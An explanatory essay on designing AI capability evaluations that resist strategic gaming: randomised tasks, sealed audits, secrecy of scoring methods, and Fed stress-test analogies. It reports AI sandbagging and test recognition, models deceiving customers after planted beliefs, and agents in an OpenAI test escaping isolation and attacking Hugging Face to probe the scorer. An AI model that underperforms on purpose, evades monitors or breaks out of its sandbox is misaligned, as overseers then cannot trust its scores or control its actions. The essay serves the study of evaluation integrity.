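Choosing tasks at random matters most when someone has to prepare before the tasks are drawn. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies developers who want high scores. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks, the developer trains a model, and the evaluator then draws the tasks and publishes the score. Society cares about a set of tasks, F, but the evaluator knows about only some of them.

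If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer trains for those, because nothing else affects the score. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed set that leaves out part of F is certain to produce the best model for society. Their proof gives a task outside the set so much importance that the model best at that task is also the best overall. The theorem therefore shows that a published set can fail badly, but not that it always will.

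Now suppose the evaluator draws a single task at random. The developer does best by maximising average performance over all the tasks that it thinks might come up. The loss to society, compared with the best possible model, is at most

4B × TV.

B is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any one task. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the developer's beliefs about the test are from what matters to society. It is 0 if they match perfectly and 1 if they don't overlap. If society cares equally about two skills and the developer thinks there is a 60% chance that the task will test the first, TV is 0.1 and the loss is at most 0.4B. (A slightly more careful version of the proof halves this.)

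The guarantee depends on what the developer believes about the evaluator's tasks. An evaluator with tasks for only four of eight skills can't test the other four, however it draws its tasks. The developer will train for those other skills only if it wrongly thinks the evaluator may test them. If it knows which tasks the evaluator has, it can ignore everything else, as it could if the tasks were published.

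### Noise and leaks

A single task gives a very noisy score. If a model's scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of σ, the average over k tasks has a standard deviation of about σ/√k, provided k is small compared with the number available. More tasks per round make the score more precise, but they also tell the developer more about what the evaluator tests. Truong and colleagues show that after t rounds the loss is at most

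4B × kt/(kt + |F|),

where |F| is the number of tasks in the universe. This assumes that the developer starts with the right view of what matters to society and gradually learns what the evaluator actually tests.

The table uses a universe of 1,000 tasks, 100 rounds, and a σ of 20 points.

| Tasks per round, k | Tasks seen after 100 rounds, kt | Upper limit on the loss | Noise in each score (points) |
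|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.36B | 20 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2B | 6.3 |

The second limit is uninformative because the loss can never be more than B. With 10 tasks per round, the formula guarantees nothing after about 33 rounds, though the actual loss may still be small.

An evaluator can slow this down by changing what it tests. If it shifts a tenth of the test's weight to neglected areas in each round, old observations go out of date, and the developer never has more than the equivalent of about 100 useful ones. The limit from leakage then stays near 0.36B even with 10 tasks per round. This is hard because the evaluator has to discover which areas it has neglected, perhaps from users' complaints, and build new tests for them. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

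Developers may also see the tasks when they run a test on their own servers. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a system that uses encrypted memory to hide the benchmark from the developer and the model's weights from the evaluator. Its creators tried it on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google DeepMind model, with a private safety benchmark.

### The MMLU-Pro simulation

Truong and colleagues tested their theory in a simulation based on real exam results. They took the answers of 48 AI models to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and fitted a statistical model with eight underlying skills. They then simulated the game with 400 tasks in total. The evaluator knew about four of the skills, which left it with 90 of them. The developer had a fixed budget to divide among the skills, and an equal split was best for society.

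Suppose, for simplicity, that each task tests one skill, that scores are proportional to skill, and that the squares of the eight skill levels can add up to at most 1. A balanced model has a level of about 0.35 in every skill. A model trained only for the four skills on the published test has 0.5 in those and 0 in the others, for an average of 0.25 across all eight. It scores 41% higher than the balanced model on the published test but is 29% worse overall.

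In the simulation, publishing more tasks didn't solve this problem, because they all covered the same four skills. With one random task, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough practice tasks came close to the best result for society. But the simulated developer behaved as if the evaluator might test any skill it knew about, when in fact the evaluator could not test half of them. The result therefore shows how much a developer's uncertainty could help, but not whether real developers are that uncertain.

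Over 200 rounds, the loss kept growing if the evaluator never corrected its choice of tasks, and it grew faster when the evaluator used more tasks per round. With corrections, the loss rose at first and then fell. The worst combination was many tasks and few corrections, which the researchers think describes many existing benchmarks. Their formula for the best number of tasks per round was only a rough guide. It gave about 10 for slow corrections and 12 for faster ones, but the best numbers in the simulation were 3 and 34. With faster corrections, a wide range of numbers worked almost equally well.

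Randomising the tasks helps mainly against sandbagging by developers. A developer that wants a low score on a published biology test can train its model to fail those questions and leave the rest of its biology knowledge intact. If the test could contain any biology question, the developer would have to damage the model's biology knowledge in general, which would make it a worse product. Randomising helps little against a model that decides for itself when to underperform, because the model sees each question before it answers and can recognise a dangerous topic even if nobody could have predicted the wording.

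### Random audits

An evaluator may have a method that works but takes too long to use on every test. In the auditing game, for example, the blue team ran out of time before it trained any model on the hacking challenges. If a model or its developer can predict which tests the evaluator will use the method on, the model can underperform on the others. If the evaluator chooses the tests at random, underperformance on any of them could be detected.

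*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates how likely an auditor is to catch a fault in how an organisation handles data. The auditor has time to inspect 8 of the organisation's 20 controls, and has an 80% chance of spotting a fault in any control it inspects. The chance of catching a given fault is then 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% in one audit, and 1 − 0.68³ = 69% over three. The same calculation would apply to an evaluator who trained a model on a fresh random choice of 8 tests out of 20 each time. If the evaluator always picked the same 8, the model could sandbag on the other 12 with no risk of detection.

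Whether 32% is enough depends on the stakes. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who can qualify honestly at a cost of 0.6 or invent some assets at a cost of 0.2, and who loses 2 if the lender finds out. If the lender detects 5% of such lies, lying has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant lies. The break-even detection rate is 20%, where lying costs 0.2 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.6, the same as honesty. Auditing beyond that point does harm in their model, because audits also flag honest people. When applicants differ in how much they would lose by being caught, the best audit rate may still leave some of them cheating.

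Under the earlier condition for deterrence, a 32% chance of detection deters sandbagging only if the total loss from being caught is more than three times as bad as the restrictions.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) examines which claims an auditor should check most often. For a given penalty, a false claim that is worth more to the person making it needs a higher audit rate. In AI testing, this would mean checking low scores most often on the tests where a high score has the worst consequences for the model. The paper also finds that an auditor gains nothing by adjusting the rates after seeing all the claims, but this assumes a population so large that no single agent affects the overall pattern, which an evaluator with five models can't assume.

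### Sealed audits of real use

Evaluators can also choose the occasions at random by taking their sample from work that the model is already doing. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, describes a way to do this that neither the model nor the auditor can manipulate:

1. Before the work starts, the auditor draws a random list of tasks to check, such as the 14th, the 203rd and the 377th to arrive.
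2. The auditor publishes a cryptographic commitment to the list, which works like a sealed envelope.
3. The model does all the work without knowing which tasks are on the list.
4. An independent judge marks the listed tasks, and the auditor opens the envelope.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains that a commitment must be both hiding and binding. Hiding means that the published code reveals nothing about the list, which keeps the model from treating the listed tasks differently. Binding means that the auditor can't later open the commitment to show a different list, such as one made up of convenient tasks chosen after seeing the results.

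An ordinary test can be badly biased if the model recognises it. Suppose a model succeeds at 60% of tasks in real use. In a separate test it recognises 90% of the tasks as test tasks, and it suppresses 80% of its successes on those. In 100 test tasks, it succeeds on 6 of the 10 it doesn't recognise and on an average of 10.8 of the 90 it does. Its measured success rate is

0.6 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 16.8%.

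In a sealed audit the model can't recognise the listed tasks, so the expected result is 60%. With 400 tasks, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points.

deVadoss applies the same formula to systems that want to look safe. In that example, an audit of 400 tasks is supposed to pass a system only if it fails less than 5% of the time. A system with a true failure rate of 6%, which recognises every audit task and suppresses 60% of its failures on them, passes an ordinary audit 74% of the time and a sealed one 0.2% of the time. These are calculations, and deVadoss did not test a real system. Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave badly because it realises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

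The sealed audit requires that someone can mark the work afterwards, that the model cannot see the marking while it is working, and that the judge is independent of the company being audited. The audit measures what the model does in real use, which may be less than it can do.

A more serious limitation is that dangerous tasks may be very rare in ordinary use, or never occur. In deVadoss's example, an auditor needs 312 examples of one kind of task to draw reliable conclusions about it. That means sampling 31,200 tasks if that kind makes up 1% of the work, and 312 million if it makes up one task in a million. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes work for which companies probably don't yet use these models. The evaluator could add such tasks to the real ones, but they might stand out because they are so unusual,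 and the bias would return.

A sealed audit also comes too late to inform the decision to release a model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried a substitute at OpenAI, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a uniform random sample of real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. The new model showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as in real use. They measured misbehaviour, but the sampling would work the same way for ability. Among types of disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test made of prompts that had previously caused problems. It also made some large errors. One kind of cheating was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues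 still consider traditional tests crucial for rare, severe risks, which are the risks that dangerous-capability tests address.

### Why the no-value theorem doesn't rule this out

Ben-Porath and colleagues proved that randomising the outcome does not help the evaluator when models lose nothing by hiding ability and the theorem's other conditions hold. They treated the evidence each kind of model can show or withhold as fixed. Randomising the tasks and the timing of tests changes what a model can withhold, because it can withhold evidence selectively only if it knows when someone is collecting it.

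Take the earlier population in which a quarter of models can score 80 and the rest only 30. If the strong models recognise every test task, all models score 30 and the best estimate for each of them is 42.5. Now suppose the evaluator hides the test tasks among ordinary work, and the strong models recognise only 90% of them. They still perform at 80 on the rest, so their average score is

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 80 = 35.

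With 2,000 tasks, luck typically moves a score by only about one point, so the evaluator can tell a score of 35 from a score of 30 and correctly report capabilities of 80 and 30 respectively. The occasions are random, but the formula that turns scores into estimates is fixed. Given these scores, choosing between estimates at random would only add error, by both the theorem and Jensen's inequality.

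The strong models could respond by performing at 30 on both tests and ordinary work. All scores would then be the same again, and the best estimate would go back to 42.5. But hiding their ability would then have a downside for the models, because they would have to do badly at real work too, and the theorem assumes that hiding has no downside.

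## Should the evaluator keep its methods secret?

A random draw can protect an evaluator even when the model knows the odds. Keeping the odds or the whole method secret adds protection only if the model behaves better when it has to guess than when it knows, and only if the secret lasts.

### What there is to hide

| Hidden item | What the model gains by knowing it | How it might get out |
|---|---|---|
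| Test questions | Memorised answers, or a plan for which questions to fail | Training data, repeated use, tests run on the developer's own servers |
| Scoring code | Ways to get marks without doing the task, or to fail without attracting attention | The benchmark's paper, published code, a break-in |
| Threshold | The exact amount of shading it needs | Policy documents, past decisions |
| Correction | The extra shading that cancels it | Published methods, past estimates |
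| Detection method | The patterns to avoid | Research papers, trial and error |

A constant correction is the easiest of these to work out. A developer who knows its model scored 60 and sees an estimate of 70 only has to subtract. Finding a threshold takes longer, but a developer who can submit versions with different scores can halve the remaining range with each decision. On a scale from 0 to 100, seven decisions are enough to find the threshold to the nearest point. Questions that the evaluator draws afresh from a large pool are much harder to predict, because old questions reveal little about the next ones.

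The model itself rarely sees past decisions, but its developer does and can train it accordingly.

### The argument for opacity

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would have to study the whole syllabus if they didn't know which part the exam would cover. In 2004, Bevan and Hood made a similar case about English hospitals, which were gaming a published list of performance indicators. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when the argument holds.

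Suppose a worker has ten hours to divide between two tasks and finds one slightly easier, but the employer doesn't know which. If the employer pays 1 per hour for either task, the worker spends all ten hours on the easier one and earns 10. Now suppose the employer instead commits to tossing a coin, which will decide which task pays 2 per hour and which pays nothing. Working on only one task earns either 20 or 0, while splitting the time equally earns 10 for certain. A worker who dislikes risk will split the time almost equally.

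The worker still bears some risk and wants more pay in return. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent scheme is better if the worker has no private information about the tasks, if the worker hardly minds risk, or if the employer doesn't care enough about balance. Opacity is better if, for example, the worker has only a slight private preference between the tasks, because a little uncertainty then produces nearly equal effort.

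This fits a developer who wants high scores and knows which tests are easiest to inflate. The evaluator wants models that are good at everything, not just at those tests.

The argument for secrecy fits a sandbagging model less well. Suppose a model could deliberately underperform on a biology test, a hacking test or both, and doesn't know which will count for more. If it dislikes risk, it will underperform on both. The evaluator has no reason to want this, because underperforming equally on both avoids the uneven scores that might arouse suspicion if the model underperformed only on biology.

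### The price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, come to a much less favourable view of secrecy. They study an organisation that designs its rule for people who know it, and then keeps the rule secret anyway. The price of opacity is the increase in errors that results:

price = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f).

Here f is the actual rule and f̂ is the rule people believe is in use. The first term is the share of wrong decisions when people respond to f̂ but the organisation applies f.

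For example, suppose loan applicants' credit scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The bank wants to lend to everyone above 0, and any applicant will inflate their score by up to 2 points if that gets them the loan. The bank therefore sets its threshold at 2, which every applicant whose original score is above 0 can reach and no one else can.

| Where applicants think the threshold is | Good applicants the bank rejects | Wrong decisions |
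|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | None | 0% |
| 1.9 | Everyone with a true score between 0 and 2 | 48% |
| 2.1 | Those with a true score between 0 and 0.1 | 4% |

In the second row, applicants think the threshold is 1.9 when it is 2, so they inflate their scores to 1.9 and fall just short. This small misunderstanding makes nearly half the decisions wrong, even though the two thresholds would give different results for only 0.6% of applicants if nobody inflated their scores.

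Ghalme and colleagues simulated this set-up with applicants who learned the rule from a sample of past decisions. Keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points when applicants saw only a few decisions, and the increase levelled off at around 30 points after about 100. In an experiment with 20,222 real loan requests and simulated responses, the increase fell from about 9 points to 4 as the samples grew to 4,096 decisions. Applicants with few connections to other borrowers had less to learn from, so secrecy would hurt them most.

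Secrecy can also reduce the evaluator's errors. If the bank in the example knew that applicants always guessed the threshold 0.1 too low, it could set the threshold at 0 and make no mistakes, because everyone who inflated their score would stop just below it. Secrecy works well for an organisation that knows what people wrongly believe, but it usually makes their beliefs harder to know.

Something similar can happen with sandbagging. In the earlier example with a 30-point correction and restrictions above 70, a strategic model with a capability of 60 scores 40 and avoids restrictions it doesn't need. If it thinks the correction is only 20, it will score 50, and the evaluator will estimate its capability at 80 and restrict it. A model with a capability of 80 is restricted whatever it believes. Secrecy therefore causes more safe models to be restricted by mistake without catching any more dangerous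 ones.

A secret correction of 10 points gives the right estimate for a model that expects no correction and shades its score by 10, but it can do worse than a published correction if the model suspects a correction of unknown size. If that model loses nothing by shading, it can hide all 30 points. With a capability of 80, it would score 50 and get an estimate of 60. If the evaluator had published the correction, the model would have stopped at a score of 60, and the estimate would have been 70.

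### What an informed model does differently

How well secrecy works depends on how agents fill in what they don't know, and Podimata notes that researchers have no standard way to model this. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) assumes that agents respond to a weighted average of past rules. Each older rule gets γ times the weight of the one after it, so a γ near 1 means a long memory.

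They find that hiding the current rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ) or by k_in, depending on the circumstances. With γ = 0.9, the first factor is 10. k_in is the largest number of different starting points from which agents can end up looking the same. If a model can hide up to 30 points and scores are whole numbers, models with true scores from 40 to 70 can all score 40, so k_in would be 31.

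The second factor arises because agents leave their features alone when they can see that no manipulation would help, so the decision-maker sees what they are really like. Agents who don't know the rule may manipulate anyway. Likewise, a model that cares only about avoiding restrictions, and knows it can't avoid them, has no reason to underperform deliberately. If the evaluator hides the threshold or the correction, the model may underperform in case it works.

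The assumption about memory suits AI models reasonably well, because much of what they know about testing comes from documents written before their training ended. But the theory also assumes that the decision-maker finds out after each decision whether it was right, and an evaluator facing a possible sandbagger usually can't. The results are also for worst cases and for decision-makers who don't randomise, so an evaluator shouldn't expect secrecy to make things ten times worse in practice.

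*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* explains why openness can help a decision-maker even when there is an adversary. The adversary picks the applicants and wants the decision-maker to make mistakes, while the applicants only want to be accepted. Uncertainty hampers the adversary, but it also makes the applicants' behaviour harder to control. A model is more like the applicants if it wants a low estimate, and more like the adversary if it wants the evaluator to be wrong.

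The paper's algorithms use this difference by openly accepting every applicant at randomly chosen times. Applicants then have no reason to manipulate their features, so the decision-maker sees the true ones. An AI evaluator could similarly announce that scores from certain tests will never lead to restrictions. But the model would have to believe the announcement, and it may still expect the evaluator to use the results in later tests or on later models, whereas each applicant in the theory appears only once.

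Openness can also help by directing a developer's effort. In *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) work through an example with three kinds of harm, where the first matters three times as much as each of the others. If the auditor gives all three equal attention, the developer works equally on all of them, and the total harm, weighted by importance, is 4.19. If the auditor announces that it will concentrate on the first, the developer does too. The other two harms then rise from 0.84 to 0.95 each, but the weighted total falls to 3.97. If the auditor had shifted its attention secretly, the developer's effort would not have changed, so the harm would have stayed the same.

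### Agents that tried to learn how the scoring worked

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, describes how about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concludes that the agents' main motive seems to have been to understand how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

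The agents quickly found a way to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But they had inferred from the benchmark's published paper that the scorer would also check how they got the answers. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the answers. Instead, they put a great deal of work into finding ways to deceive or tamper with the evaluation.

This case is evidence both for and against secrecy. The agents didn't use the easiest way to cheat because they held a false belief about the scoring, so telling them the truth would have raised their scores without making those scores more accurate. But not knowing exactly how the scorer worked also gave them a reason to attack other systems. OpenAI could have avoided part of this problem by implementing the check, which would have made the published description true.

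These agents were trying to get high scores, and many of them had tasks that flaws in the benchmark made impossible. A sandbagging model has an easier job and might never need to look at the scoring code. METR's investigation was also limited, as three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. Even so, an evaluator can no longer assume that scoring details will stay secret just because the agents under test aren't supposed to see them.

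### Learning about tests from training data

A model can learn the evaluator's method without breaking into anything if its training data describes that method. *Propensities Please* shows that models can learn this way. Its researchers trained models on synthetic documents, which are invented texts written as if some claim were true. The models learned the claim and later acted on it, much as they would with a fact from their original training.

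In one experiment, researchers falsely labelled harmless questions as part of a dangerous-capability test. At first the model, Kimi K2.6, often doubted the label, and it sandbagged on 43% of the questions. After training on documents that supported the label, it sandbagged on 96%. It never sandbagged without the label, before or after the training.

The experimenters designed their documents to be convincing and consistent with one another. A real evaluation method might appear in only a few papers, which could contradict each other or be out of date by the time of the test. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn about tests this way, but it doesn't measure how often they do. The agents in the OpenAI test also got their mistaken idea of the scorer from a paper, though they may have read it during the test. An evaluator who publishes a method should assume that future models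 will know it, perhaps inaccurately.

### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

Bank regulators have faced the same choice. Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses its own models to calculate how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. The results help determine how much capital each bank must hold. For years the Fed kept important details of these models secret, because banks that knew them could change their business to get better results without reducing their risk.

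Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, accept that secrecy deters this kind of gaming, but argue that it can also deter useful investment. Suppose a loan would earn a bank 1, failing the stress test would cost it 10, and the bank thinks there is a 20% chance that the loan would make it fail. The expected loss is 2, so the bank turns the loan down, even if the Fed would have been happy with it. Similarly, a developer who doesn't know how a biology test works might remove harmless and useful knowledge from its models to be safe. Leitner and Williams show that when the regulator can also choose the standard for passing, secrecy is the wrong choice if the regulator is sufficiently uncertain about the banks.

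The Fed has largely given up the secrecy. In November 2025, it invited comments on the models and proposed publishing full documentation of them every year (Federal Reserve, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models*, 2025). The 2026 test mostly used the previous year's models while the Fed collected comments (Federal Reserve, *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology*, 2026). In February 2026, the Fed decided to leave the capital requirements based on the test unchanged until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took the comments into account (Federal Reserve, 2026).

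The Federal Reserve (2026) finalized the changes on September 30, 2026. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the vote was 6–1 and that the Fed will ask every year for comments on the models and the imagined recessions. The Fed will also average each bank's results over two years.

It is too early to know how much gaming this will cause. The clearest danger is probably publishing the scenarios as well as the models. The Fed proposed its 2026 scenarios in October 2025 and adopted very similar ones in February, so banks knew roughly what the test would contain months before it was final. That matters if they can still change the holdings the test will cover.

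Openness is also safer with banks than with AI models. A bank has to hold real assets, which the Fed can examine, and changing them usually costs money, whereas a model may be able to change its answers without giving anything up.

### What secrecy does to outside scrutiny

The Fed's decision to wait for comments suggests that it expected outsiders to find things worth correcting. AI evaluations can also be wrong in many ways, and only people who can see the method are likely to notice. If a laboratory reports an estimate of 62 and keeps its correction secret, nobody outside can tell whether the model scored 62 or the laboratory added 22 to a score of 40. Secrecy also lets the laboratory choose a convenient correction after seeing the score.

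Publishing the methods isn't enough to let outsiders check an evaluation. Readers of the paper behind OpenAI's hacking test might have thought that the scorer checked how agents got their answers, and METR's researchers needed access to OpenAI's systems and staff to establish what had happened. An evaluator who has to keep some details from models could still show those details to outside auditors in confidence. This protects against errors and dishonesty, though each additional person with access makes a leak more likely.

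### A public method with a secret key

Cryptographers' standard answer comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured a full description of it. Only the key should have to stay secret. Kerckhoffs's principle lets experts look for weaknesses in the method, and a leaked key does limited damage because the users can easily replace it.

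Ghalme and colleagues quote Hardt and colleagues' 2016 paper on strategic classification, which warns that secrecy is not a robust defence because information about a rule may leak and outsiders can often learn the rule from its decisions. A threshold or a correction therefore works poorly as a secret key. It stays the same from one test to the next, each decision reveals something about it, and the evaluator can't replace it with a random number without making the estimates worse.

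The best secrets for an evaluator to keep are the questions newly drawn for a test and the list of ordinary tasks used in a sealed audit. The evaluator can replace either after every test and prove afterwards that it followed the published procedure. The list is more useful against a sandbagging model, because the model can recognise a dangerous question but can't tell which ordinary tasks are tests.

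The analogy is limited because a good cipher keeps messages unreadable even after its method is published, while a sound test for sandbagging may keep its false-alarm rate but lose its ability to detect sandbagging. The below-chance test, for example, caught none of the volunteers who knew to avoid scoring below chance.

This makes detection methods the strongest candidates for temporary secrecy. An evaluator could use a new method privately for a while and publish it once newer ones were ready. It should use the method only to raise suspicion, never to clear a model. If the method leaks without the evaluator knowing, it may catch fewer sandbaggers, but the evaluator won't have cleared any dangerous models because of it. Outside auditors would still need to check the false-alarm rate, since developers can't challenge a method they have never seen.

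The evaluator should be willing to publish the estimator itself. If its stated error rate depends on secrecy, the evaluator cannot know when that rate stops being accurate.

### Should evaluators shape what a model believes?

An evaluator could teach the model something false about a test instead of hiding the truth. The synthetic documents in *Propensities Please* suggest two uses for this.

One method is to give a model a reason to sandbag and see whether it does, as in the experiment with Kimi K2.6. An increase in sandbagging suggests that the model will underperform when it believes high scores have bad consequences. The researchers treat their measurements as lower bounds. If sandbagging doesn't increase, the model may be honest, but it may also not have believed the documents or cared enough about the consequences.

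The second use is closer to estimating capability. An evaluator could train a copy of the model on documents that convince it that its scores have no consequences, and then test the copy. A high score that came from real ability would be a valid lower limit on what the copy can do, however it came to believe the documents. The documents contain no solutions, so they should teach the copy less about the tasks than training on correct answers would. *Propensities Please* did not try this on a model that was already sandbagging, but it did convince models that nobody was monitoring them. In one case, Kimi K2.6 played a sales assistant with a hidden goal of selling as much as possible, and it withheld important information from the customer in 90% of conversations, up from 11%.

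Another problem is that the training often damaged the models' reasoning, though an extra training step largely prevented this and scores on ordinary capability tests hardly changed. All the sandbagging came from a model the researchers had prompted to sandbag. They also warn that very advanced models might discount a planted belief because it seemed too convenient, or might resist the training.

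If evaluators often plant false beliefs in models, their honest announcements could also become less effective. Suppose a model would lose ten times as much from restrictions as from hiding its ability, and hiding would certainly prevent the restrictions. If an evaluator truthfully says that a test has no consequences, the model will answer honestly only if it is at least 90% sure that this is true. A model that has read about evaluators planting false beliefs has good reason to be less sure. The same doubt would weaken an amnesty, a lottery or an inspector's announced strategy, because each works only if the other side believes the promise.

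Evaluators can limit the damage by planting beliefs only in copies that they delete after the test, and by keeping false claims and real commitments in separate channels. Where they can, they should make the useful belief true. For example, a model is easier to test when it expects random checks on its ordinary work. If evaluators really run those checks, they lose nothing when the model finds out.
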